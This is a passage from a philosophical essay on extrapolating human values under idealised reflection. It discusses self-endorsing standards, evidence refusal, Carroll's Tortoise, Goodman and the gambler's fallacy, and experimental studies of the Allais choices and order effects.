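Greta and Walter each keep the standard they started with. Both standards are self-endorsing, meaning that a person who judges by one will choose to keep it. This doesn't show that an extrapolation has succeeded, because bad standards can be self-endorsing too. Someone could print a second almanac with the same first page and the opposite forecasts, and its believers would keep their standard just as Walter keeps his, although the two almanacs can't both be right. A cult's standard could also be self-endorsing, if its training taught recruits that the training had helped them see the truth.

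Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, gives an even simpler case, in which someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way of learning about atoms, people could do physics without observing anything.

Yudkowsky admits that Greta's kind of reasoning is also circular. He expects the future to resemble the past because that expectation has worked in the past. He thinks it matters whether the person would let any evidence count against the reasoning. If methods with good records began to fail, Greta would have reason, by her own standard, to doubt it. Walter has similar evidence and sets it aside. Every wrong forecast is a reason to doubt the almanac, and therefore its first page. Yudkowsky also grants in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that if the Bible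 had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else, we might take its statements about its own origin seriously, and we would then be reasoning as Joan does.

This gives Greta, but not Walter, a good reason to prefer her standard to his. He can answer that only people who already care about failed predictions will care whether a standard is exposed to them. A standard can also be exposed to failure without being sensible. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think an event becomes less likely the more often it has happened. Asked why they keep using a rule that never works, they reply that it has never worked before, so the rule would fail its own test only if it started to work.

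The sequence can also go wrong when every step looks reasonable. Suppose a woman believes only sources that are right at least 95 times in 100. She decides that 94 would be nearly as reliable and would save her some time. Her next self thinks the same about 93. After 45 such changes, each approved by the version of her before it, she trusts sources that are right only half the time, which would have appalled her at the start.

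Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) discuss this danger for people who can modify their own minds. One suggests trying each change for a while and then letting the earlier self decide whether to keep it. Another points out that short trials would catch sudden disasters but miss slow drift. He would also give his present self a veto over major changes, but recognises that a cleverer but worse later self might persuade the present one to accept them. Yudkowsky's instruction to keep track of distance addresses the same problem, but it doesn't specify how much distance is too much, and in a renormalised procedure the later selves might decide that.

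### People who refuse the evidence

Walter at least looked at the figures, but some people would refuse to. The designers have to decide whether to give those people's idealised selves the facts anyway.

If Fred won't hear a word about box B but would be indignant to find box A empty, his case is easy. His indignation shows that he wanted the diamond, so his refusal to listen defeats his own aim. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should stop once Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people guess badly at each other's deeper wishes and are too fond of interfering. That rule doesn't quite cover this Fred, who hasn't heard the argument. Yudkowsky applies a different rule to genies. If a genie knows that a wish will kill Fred, tries to warn him, and then grants it because Fred has told it to stop answering back, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that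 and shooting Fred. On this view, a helper who is powerful and reliably right is not bound by a refusal to listen.

Fred might instead open box A, find nothing, and go home pleased that he stuck to his guess, with no indignation. In that case he isn't muddled. Perhaps he always cared more about sticking to his guesses than about diamonds. His idealised self could still learn from the procedure where the diamond is, but that may not change what he wants.

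A committed self-deceiver poses a harder problem, because he would take steps to stay ignorant. Imagine a man who suspects that some letters in his attic would show that his late father was a fraud. Given the chance, he would burn them unread and take a drug that removed the suspicion for good. He would make the same choice on any day of his life. Should his idealised self read the letters before deciding whether the man should burn them?

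A good reason to say yes is that the man doesn't know what is in the letters, and they might clear his father's name. If they do, he would be burning what he most wanted to read, and his plan would rest on a false guess, as Fred's request for box A did.

On the other side, the usual defence of adding information is that it helps people get what they want, but this man wants not to know. Giving his idealised self the letters overrules the one wish he has never wavered on. The designers can't justify that by his own attitudes, so they are relying on their view that decisions should rest on the facts.

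Railton's distinction between the actual and idealised selves removes part of the difficulty, because the idealised self can read the letters so that the actual man need not. If they are as bad as he feared, his idealised self might still want him to burn them and remain happy. But reading the letters might also change the idealised self, who might come to value honesty about his family above peace of mind and advise him accordingly. The man could then fairly complain that his idealised self no longer shares his values.

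The same argument arises on a larger scale over religious believers who think they ought to keep their faith whatever the evidence. (Many believers don't think this, and some are more like Joan.) Critics of CEV say that adding knowledge to such a committed believer would produce someone he would regard as an apostate. He might never become that person on his own, however long he lived, and he might be miserable in a world arranged to suit that person.

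Defenders can answer that the informed values are what the believer is aiming at with his present ones, and that nobody is entitled to have the whole world run on his mistakes. If his mind can't take in the truth, an AI could give him a pleasant simulated world in which he never has to. That may be tolerable for a handful of people, but nobody has shown that the number is so small. If half of humanity were like this, a procedure that set them aside would no longer identify what humanity wants.

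The dispute continued in 2026, when *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argued that even notorious rulers would probably want a flourishing world if they were secure, wise and well informed. A commenter raised the case of zealots who want there to be people in hell. The post's author guessed in reply that the vast majority of people whose minds are intact would not end up preferring false beliefs about anything important to the future, because true beliefs are so useful and people know it. The author conceded that some people rebuild their whole way of forming beliefs around a single conviction, and that a stable preference for falsehood would weaken the case if it were common, and wondered whether a simple survey could settle the matter. For now, the claim is a reasonable guess about psychology.

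Two of the replies describe how parts of a faith might survive learning the facts. One commenter suggested that a zealot could lose his belief in God but still wish for hell, if he had come to see it as part of what justice requires. Another pointed out that anyone whose wishes a superintelligence carries out is close to being a god himself, and so could make some of his beliefs true. If his religion requires a god who was crucified and rose again, he could arrange to have that experience, even if he had full information about the past.

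One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* could imagine religious people locking in their present values so that they would never abandon their faith. Another thought that someone who refuses to learn what his values have brought him has not gone through an extrapolation. This second view would settle the question by definition, much as Sidgwick's "in harmony with reason" does. That is a legitimate use of "extrapolation", but the respect for evidence then comes from whoever wrote the definition rather than from the believer.

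Arbital acknowledges that even the phrase "know more" seems value-laden, and that designers need a criterion for which changes of mind count as progress. They can't just have the AI predict what people will think in a thousand years, because by then everyone might have tried to modify their own brains and accidentally put themselves in a state of bliss. Arbital relies on the three improvements it lists for individuals, which are knowledge, argument and self-understanding, but a believer who thinks doubt is a temptation would have listed different ones.

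I don't think this means the designers should respect every refusal. A person who refuses evidence nearly always does so because of what he thinks it contains or would do to him, and he may be wrong. It therefore makes sense to inform his idealised self at least once. But if he has seen everything and still wants a procedure that shuts evidence out, that reason for informing him no longer applies, because he can't be mistaken about what the evidence contains or does to him.

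### Defending logic to someone who lacks it

So far everyone in these examples has been able to reason. If a standard of evidence can't be defended to Walter without assuming it, perhaps logic is in the same position. Lewis Carroll made the classic case for this in 1895, in a three-page dialogue that Epoché Magazine's *What's Wrong with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise* traces to the journal *Mind*. Achilles shows the Tortoise a short argument from Euclid:

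- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Therefore, those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and they can go on like this for ever.

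Achilles wants the Tortoise to follow modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Each time Achilles states the rule, the Tortoise adds it to his list of accepted statements but never applies it. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky concludes that a mind must already move from premises to conclusions before any argument can affect it. A rock doesn't do this, so it would never reach a conclusion however many premises we wrote on it.

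A commenter objected that this only postpones the problem, since the Tortoise could demand a second rule telling him to apply the first. The reply was that the mind needs a process, and a process can run without a further rule to start it. A calculator, for example, can add two numbers without a further instruction to follow its instructions.

The same holds for acting on a judgement. *Created Already In Motion* uses the made-up word "fuzzle" for whatever a mind is supposed to do. A mind could believe that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle, yet still stand there if it isn't built to do what it labels fuzzle. It could even prove that minds built to do so are more fuzzle than minds like itself, but the proof would change nothing unless the mind already tended to replace its own workings with ones it judged better. Renormalisation depends on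 such a tendency too, because a person in the sequence of standards has to start using the standard she picks, and no standard can make her do that if she isn't already disposed to.

Learning from experience also needs a starting point. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* describes an urn from which someone has drawn nine balls, three red and six white. What is the chance that the next ball is red? If you assume that the urn's maker picked a probability of red at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession:

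(3 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 4/11.

If you assume instead that the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, seven of the eleven left are red, so the answer is 7/11. If you are certain that a separate toss of a fair coin decided the colour of each ball, the answer is still 1/2, and no number of draws will change it. All three people began by giving red an even chance. They saw the same balls and made no errors in probability, but one now expects white, one expects red and one still thinks the chances are even.

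In this example, it could help if people "knew more", because they could learn how the maker filled the urn. But people's assumptions about urn-makers rest on wider assumptions about how the world tends to go, and at some point they can't use evidence to decide between those without relying on other assumptions. A person who thinks the future will be unlike the past can accept every fact about the past and still make absurd predictions.

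In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argues that we should keep questioning even our deepest assumptions, using the minds we have. He asks whether Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, works in practice, and whether the universe looks like a place where it would. He also asks whether he should trust his own brain, noting that natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna rather than for mathematics, but would also have quickly eliminated brains that learned the opposite of what experience taught. If a principle of reasoning fails this scrutiny, he says, we should change it and then re-examine everything with the improved principles.

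It is hard to see what else anyone could do, since even deciding to trust a computer instead would be one's own decision. But as a critic in the comments on *Created Already In Motion* observes, having to start somewhere does not mean that one is starting in the right place. The appeal to natural selection persuades only those who, like Greta, already accept the evidence for it.

### Possible minds and human minds

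No argument would convince every possible mind, because some possible minds reject modus ponens and others expect the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. This applies to arithmetic and the age of the Earth as much as to morality, though people sometimes see it as a problem for morality in particular. Most of us don't lose confidence in arithmetic or the age of the Earth when we learn that some possible minds couldn't be persuaded of them.

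We can set the Tortoise aside if only sane minds matter and any sufficiently sane and intelligent being would accept modus ponens. This reply is empty if "sane" just means "convinced by arguments like ours", since a man who loved ice cream could prove in the same way that every sane being loves it. We need a separate test of sanity, and a fairly good one is whether a mind tends to form true beliefs from many different kinds of evidence. The claim that such minds use modus ponens and learn from experience is then substantive. Practical survival supports it, since a creature that reasoned "I want to live, this poison would kill me, so I'll drink it" would soon die.

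But a creature can survive with less logic than the reply requires. It has to be right about dangers such as poison and cliffs, but it can be wrong about the origin of the universe all its life, and may even do better for being wrong if its neighbours share the mistake. So the survival test excludes the Tortoise and the minds that learn backwards, but not Walter.

CEV would start from existing humans, and any human who can follow an argument is already in motion in Yudkowsky's sense. Walter, for example, uses modus ponens to get a forecast from his almanac: whatever it predicts will happen, it predicts a calm day, so the day will be calm. He expects the print to be the same tomorrow as it was today, and he expects his boat to float because it floated yesterday. He relies on logic and experience throughout the day and makes an exception only for the almanac.

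His ordinary habits could also turn against the exception. According to *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, people who leave a religion notice unanswered prayers, or parts of the story that make no sense even on its own terms, using the same abilities they use for everything else. They do not have to empty their minds first. How often reflection has this effect is a question about human psychology, which arguments about possible minds cannot answer.

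The same facts make some uses of renormalisation much more likely than others. Extrapolated humans who wanted to abolish modus ponens would need it to work out a replacement, and it is hard to imagine what they would hope to gain. It is easier to imagine them voting to protect one cherished belief from evidence, because people can want that while reasoning normally about everything else.

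## Can faulty reasoning survive careful reflection?

Faulty reasoning can survive reflection if a person only brings her rules of inference into line with the inferences she accepts, because bad rules and bad inferences can be consistent with each other. A fallacy is much less likely to survive if she also learns some statistics and finds out why people make that mistake. In experiments, people who see their own inconsistencies correct many of them but keep others. The order in which people consider things also affects their conclusions, and it affects philosophers as much as other academics.

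### Goodman on rules and inferences

In 1955 Nelson Goodman tried to explain what justifies learning from experience. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect it to nourish us tomorrow. But as Hume pointed out, we can suppose without contradiction that it will poison us instead. Goodman asked what we mean by calling an inference justified. He saw no use in asking for a guarantee that a prediction will come true, since even good predictions sometimes turn out false. He began with deduction, and Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, summarise his answer before attacking it. On Goodman's account, a deductive inference is justified if it follows a valid rule, and a rule is valid if it fits the inferences we actually make and accept.

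Suppose a hospital visitor knows that all the surgeons wear blue. She sees a man in blue and concludes that he is a surgeon. Her rule seems to be that if all As are Bs, and this thing is a B, then it is an A. The same rule implies that her cat is a dog, since all dogs are mammals and her cat is a mammal. She won't accept that, so she gives up the rule, and with it her reason for thinking that the man is a surgeon. In another case, she might trust a rule more than an inference that conflicts with it, and give up the inference.

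Goodman admitted that this looks circular, because the inferences support the rules and the rules support the inferences. He thought the circle was harmless, and that agreement between the two was the only justification either needed. He said the same about induction. A prediction is justified if it follows our inductive rules, and those rules are valid if they accurately describe the predictions we are willing to make.

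If Goodman is right, the idealised self needs no outside standard of good reasoning, because she reasons well whenever her rules and inferences agree. Logic would then easily survive idealisation, but only because any rules she ended up with would count as good.

### The gambler's fallacy

Stich, a philosopher, and Nisbett, a psychologist, object that some people's rules and inferences agree with each other but are both bad. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. A roulette player who keeps losing on the same number may stick to it because he thinks it is due. Many people bet this way, and Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think these people would reject the rule if someone stated it to them.

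At least one reflective person, the philosophy professor Henry Coppée, endorsed the gambler's fallacy in print. He wrote in an 1874 logic textbook that if a face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger" until they are close to certainty. His rule agrees with his predictions, so on Goodman's account both are justified for him.

We can show that they are wrong by counting. Six tosses of a coin can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 ways, and if the coin is fair and no toss affects another, all 64 are equally likely. Only two of them begin with five heads:

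- heads, heads, heads, heads, heads, heads
- heads, heads, heads, heads, heads, tails

One ends in heads and the other in tails, so after five heads the chance of another head is still 1/2.

The count also suggests how a sensible person might go wrong. Before the first toss, 63 of the 64 sequences contain at least one tail, so it is reasonable to be almost certain of getting one. Five heads in a row rule out 62 of those 63, leaving one sequence with a tail and one without. Someone who still feels almost certain of a tail is using the odds for the whole series to predict the last toss. Stich and Nisbett mention another possible source of the error, suggested by a reviewer. The longer you have waited for a lift, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds, and people may apply this sound rule to coins and dice.

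Stich and Nisbett give two more examples. In one, people look at the following figures for a medical treatment:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

The treated patients did no better than the others, since 581 out of 664 and 287 out of 328 are both 87.5%. But many people conclude that the treatment works, because so many of the treated patients recovered. In the other example, people guess the average height of children whose parents are both taller than 94% of their sex. Such children are, on average, closer to average height than their parents, but most people expect them to be about as tall for their sex as their parents are.

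Stich and Nisbett concede that they have much better evidence that people make these inferences than that people would endorse the rules behind them. That weakens any claim about how common the problem is, but it doesn't answer the objection to Goodman. If Coppée's rule really did fit every inference he was willing to make, his case alone shows that agreement between rules and inferences doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

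### Would wider reflection remove the fallacy?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary reasoners in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, list him among those who discussed reflective equilibrium in connection with human rationality. Linguists work out the grammar of English from the sentences its speakers find acceptable, and Cohen thought that standards of reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions in a similar way. English speakers make slips when they are tired, but it would be strange to conclude that they all have the wrong grammar. Likewise, Cohen thought experiments might show that people make slips, fall for illusions or lack mathematical training, or that the experimenters have applied the wrong standard, but couldn't show that people's underlying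 ability to reason is defective.

The comparison with grammar is weakest where we can check a prediction. English speakers can't all be wrong about English grammar, because the only standard for it is how they speak, but gamblers can all be wrong about coins, because what they think doesn't change how a coin lands. Cohen can still say that the gambler already has the ability to see his mistake. Most people who bet on tails after five heads would agree that earlier flips don't affect the next one, and that belief is as much a part of their thinking as the bet is.

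This suggests a better defence of Goodman. A person should weigh a rule and the bets that go with it against her other rules, her general beliefs, and whatever statistics and psychology she can learn. Philosophers call the result a wide reflective equilibrium. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls says that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", so "coins have no memory" belongs in the equilibrium along with a hunch about the next toss. A gambler who considers all of this will find that the fallacy conflicts with the count of 64 sequences, with records of real tosses, and with his own view of how coins work. Psychology can also explain why the mistaken hunch feels right, which makes it easier to give up.

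Stich and Nisbett agree that this often works. When they met people who endorsed the fallacy, they asked whether past throws of a die affect later ones. People said no, couldn't explain how a number could then become due, and were ready to change their minds. But Stich and Nisbett also tried the opposite argument on a few people who had rejected the fallacy: if a coin is fair, heads and tails should come out about equal in the long run, so after a streak of heads there must be extra tails to make up for it. Their listeners began to waver, and Stich and Nisbett stopped "for obvious moral reasons". They doubted that good rules are any easier to teach than bad ones that sound plausible, and concluded that the same person could end up with different rules depending on who guided her.

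A clever professor can persuade people of the gambler's fallacy in an afternoon, but more reflection would reveal the flaw in the argument. If a fair coin lands heads five times and we then toss it another 1,000 times, we should expect about 500 more heads. That makes about 505 heads in 1,005 tosses, or 50.2%. The proportion gets close to a half without any extra tails, because the first five heads become a smaller part of the total. An idealised self who knew the arguments on both sides and this calculation would have no reason to return to the fallacy. Other questions may be much harder to settle by calculation.

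A defender of Goodman might instead accept that the gambler's rule is justified for the gambler, though not for us. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre. They point out that the gambler can also ask people who understand probability, so they consider the view that a rule is justified if it fits the reflective practice of experts. They reject this too, since a person who says the experts are wrong may be foolish but doesn't contradict himself. They conclude that someone who calls a rule justified is saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people he considers appropriate. On this view, some disagreements about who those people are have no rational solution. Stich's later paper *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* extended his attack to a whole tradition of thinking about knowledge.

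Anyone who designs an extrapolation procedure faces the same question, because "reasoned better" has to mean better by somebody's standards. If the designers use statisticians' standards, the gambler's fallacy is removed immediately, but if they use each person's own standards, its removal depends on what else that person believes.

The woman who distrusts left-handed people because two of them cheated her could be asked whether two dishonest right-handed people would show that right-handed people are dishonest. She has right-handed friends and relatives, so she would say no. Her reasoning about left-handed people would then conflict with her reasoning about everyone else, and the obvious solution would be to give up her reasoning about left-handed people. But she could also decide that they are a special case, and dismiss every new objection in the same way. She would then resemble Walter,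 who trusts his almanac over any record of its mistakes. Many more people have a motive to protect a prejudice like this than to protect a belief about coins.

### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have usually described the back-and-forth between rules and judgements only loosely. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into a model that a computer can run. In the model, an imaginary thinker has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she currently accepts, and a theory, which is a small set of principles. The model also contains a stock of arguments that determine which sentences follow from others and which conflict.

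The model rates each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities. Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles. Faithfulness is how close the commitments remain to those she started with. The overall score is a weighted sum:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f determine how much each quality matters. The thinker first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that does best. Then she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that do best. She repeats these steps until neither changes.

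A simplified example shows how this could preserve a fallacy. Suppose a gambler starts with three commitments:

1. Past tosses have no effect on later ones.
2. After five heads, tails is more likely.
3. After five tails, heads is more likely.

He considers two theories, each consisting of one principle. The first is that past tosses have no effect, which fits commitment 1 but conflicts with 2 and 3. The second is that a side becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear, which fits 2 and 3 but conflicts with 1. If we simply count commitments, the second theory fits better, so he adopts it. He then adjusts his commitments to the theory. Unless faithfulness has a large weight, he removes the contradiction by dropping commitment 1, the only one that was correct.

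Suppose he starts with three more commitments: that all 64 sequences of six tosses are equally likely, that in long records heads follows five heads about half the time, and that people often mistake coins for things like lifts. The first two clearly favour the theory that past tosses have no effect, which now fits three commitments against two. The third explains why the fallacy tempted him, but doesn't favour either theory. He therefore adopts the better theory and drops the fallacy. He follows the same procedure in both cases, and the result differs only because he starts with more information.

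*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, DebateLab@KIT's web page about the project, reports that the process always reaches a point where nothing changes. That point may not be a good state. A theory in the model has to be consistent, so commitments that match it perfectly are consistent too. But faithfulness pulls the commitments back towards where they started, and the process can stop before they match the theory. How often a simulation ends with consistent commitments therefore depends on the weights and the initial commitments.

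Beisbart and colleagues argue that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments, which is weaker than claiming that it will. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later technical report, tests the original model and three variants across a wide range of settings. It measures how far they tend to produce consistency, and whether they reach the highest possible score and a full equilibrium. These are sensible things to measure because the process, though guaranteed to stop, could do so without achieving any of them.

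In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built another model, in which every thinker is certain to reach an equilibrium. They still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Simulated thinkers are much simpler than people, so such models can't predict what humanity would conclude. But they do show that knowing someone has reflected until their views were stable doesn't tell us which views they hold, or even whether those views are consistent.

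### The Allais choices

Experimenters have also studied what real people do when they notice a conflict in their own choices. Much of this work goes back to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the first, you can have either:

- A: $1 million for certain; or
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

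In the second, you can have either:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing; or
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They would rather not risk a certain million, but once they will probably get nothing anyway, they give up one percentage point of probability for a much larger prize. The trouble is easier to see if we imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

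| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. In *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Weber describes the second pair as the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both gambles. According to the sure-thing principle, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Anyone who follows it will choose either A and C or B and D.

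We can also put this in terms of expected utility, which is the value of each outcome to the person multiplied by its probability and added up. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the values of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B has

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Someone who prefers D to C has

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

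Both can't be true, whatever values the person gives to the three outcomes.

Leonard Savage, the statistician who defended the sure-thing principle, chose A and D when Allais put the question to him. After thinking about the tickets he switched from D to C, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error. Someone who chooses B and gets nothing has given up a certain million, which he may reasonably want to avoid, whereas someone who chooses D and gets nothing would probably have got nothing with C too.

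The case therefore differs from the gambler's fallacy. The gambler has a false belief about the next toss, whereas someone who chooses A and D may understand the probabilities perfectly. That person's preferences lack choice coherence, but it is disputed whether this makes them irrational. The experiments can show whether people agree with Savage once they see the conflict, but they can't settle the dispute.

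### What people do when they see the conflict

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. People who had violated the principle then read an argument for following it, and people who had followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they were allowed to choose again, few people changed their minds, and violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

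This was weak evidence, since it involved so few people and no real money, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) notes that later experiments with real payments have supported it. In one, 60 of 147 people violated the principle at first, and 32 of them changed their choices to follow it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to the choices that Allais defended and 2 violated the principle in the opposite way, so the total number of people violating it rose from 60 to 61. As Stich and Nisbett suspected, argument led people in both directions here, although neither argument was a trick.

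Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead had people choose their own rules first. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between gambles, including transitivity and independence. Independence means that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third gamble. The Allais choices violate this rule. For each rule, people could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect how much money they received.

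About 85% chose to follow the rules. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% wanted these. Everyone then chose between gambles designed to produce violations, and people who had adopted a rule violated it about as often as those who had not. Finally, each person saw her rule next to the choices that conflicted with it. She could change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. The results were as follows:

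| | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. One participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and in the end let the rule decide all of them. But the result for independence is much less impressive than the total. In a follow-up with 500 people online, those who had adopted independence and violated it changed their choices to fit in 31% of cases, the same rate as those who had adopted its opposite.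 If people are as willing to change their choices for a rule that makes no sense, the changes are little evidence that the sensible rule appeals to them.

The follow-up included a test of whether people stop to think when the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence axiom (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). So it would be rash to assume that a more reflective person would always keep the axiom.

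Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each rule separately, allowing for the same people having supplied many of the answers. They found that, when revising, people favoured the sensible rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, if you would choose soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie, you should also choose soup when the pie has run out. They then tested this rule on 451 new participants and got the same results as the original study, but with smaller effects. They suggest that people may fail to notice that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out. If so, some of the surviving violations reflect a lack of understanding that idealisation would remove.

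In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, some of which described the same gamble in different ways. When a student's answers conflicted, the experimenters asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ and let the student revise them. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the process. In that group, inconsistent answers to different descriptions of the same gamble fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

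The students may have changed their answers because the experimenters seemed to want them to. To check, the experimenters also invited them to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones. So they weren't changing everything they were asked about, but they could still have guessed that the experimenters hoped for consistent answers. In any case, the students didn't accept every principle. Violations did not decline at all for the principle that a choice should not depend on what would have happened if things had gone differently earlier on. People who care about what might have been may have the kind of concern that Allais had in mind.

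Herweg and colleagues gave that concern more room. They thought that the absurd opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment might have made the standard ones look better, so they left them out. They also displayed the gambles so that people could see how they might come to regret a choice, as in this example:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
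| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. The first also gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so the first is better if we look only at the chance of each prize. But someone who takes it has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid €30. In the main experiment, 237 people chose between gambles like these and later reviewed all their choices, including those that had followed the rules.

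About a quarter of the results were violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The rule against choosing a gamble with worse chances was the exception, with about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

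These proportions depend heavily on whom we count. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. "Intentional" may also be too strong a word. A person who rejected a rule at first, broke it and then changed nothing would fall into this group whether she had thought hard about it or just wanted to finish the experiment. Still, 29% of the intentional group had changed their minds about the rule during the experiment, so not all of them were just trying to finish.

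### From an hour in the laboratory to ideal reflection

Benjamin and colleagues connect their experiment to theories like Railton's. They take the revised choices to be closer to what people would want after full deliberation without errors. This assumes that moving someone part of the way towards ideal conditions also moves her choices towards the ones she would make there. The assumption can fail. A student who has learned half of a subject is sometimes further from the right answer than one who knows nothing, and a person who has heard only the first objection to her view may give it up before she hears the reply. The experimenters found no sign of people changing their minds back and forth within a session, which is encouraging, but a session covers only an hour or so of thought.

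Some features of the experiments probably make inconsistency look more durable than it is. Participants get tired, and in a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that charged them $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. An idealised self would not give up out of boredom and would understand the rules better. Other features have the opposite effect. The experimenters pick out the conflicts and put them side by side on a screen, which suggests to participants that something needs fixing. The stakes are small, and people have little reason to defend a preference between two colours of lottery, but they may be more stubborn about their religion or their country.

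Idealisation therefore seems likely to remove many simple inconsistencies, especially those that people regret as soon as they see them. There is much less evidence that everyone would end up obeying the standard axioms of choice. Experiments on gambles also provide little evidence about whether people would correct bad inferences about the world, because a person can violate the independence axiom without believing anything false.

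### The order of arguments

If people can be led in either direction, the result of reflection may depend on which argument they hear first. *Morality Isn't Logical* raised this worry about moral reasoning in general. The best-known evidence comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who studied people with years of practice at careful moral argument.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) used scenarios including the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly, apparently because they want to treat the two cases alike.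 The order affected professional philosophers as much as other academics, including philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case reduced neither this effect nor the effect of describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

A 2012 study by the same pair is even more relevant to reflective equilibrium, because it found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. If a philosopher adopts a principle because of the case she saw first, and then uses it to judge new cases, the effect of the order can spread to questions unrelated to trolleys. Her final views may fit together very well, and she may have no idea that she would have reached different ones if she had seen the cases in another order.

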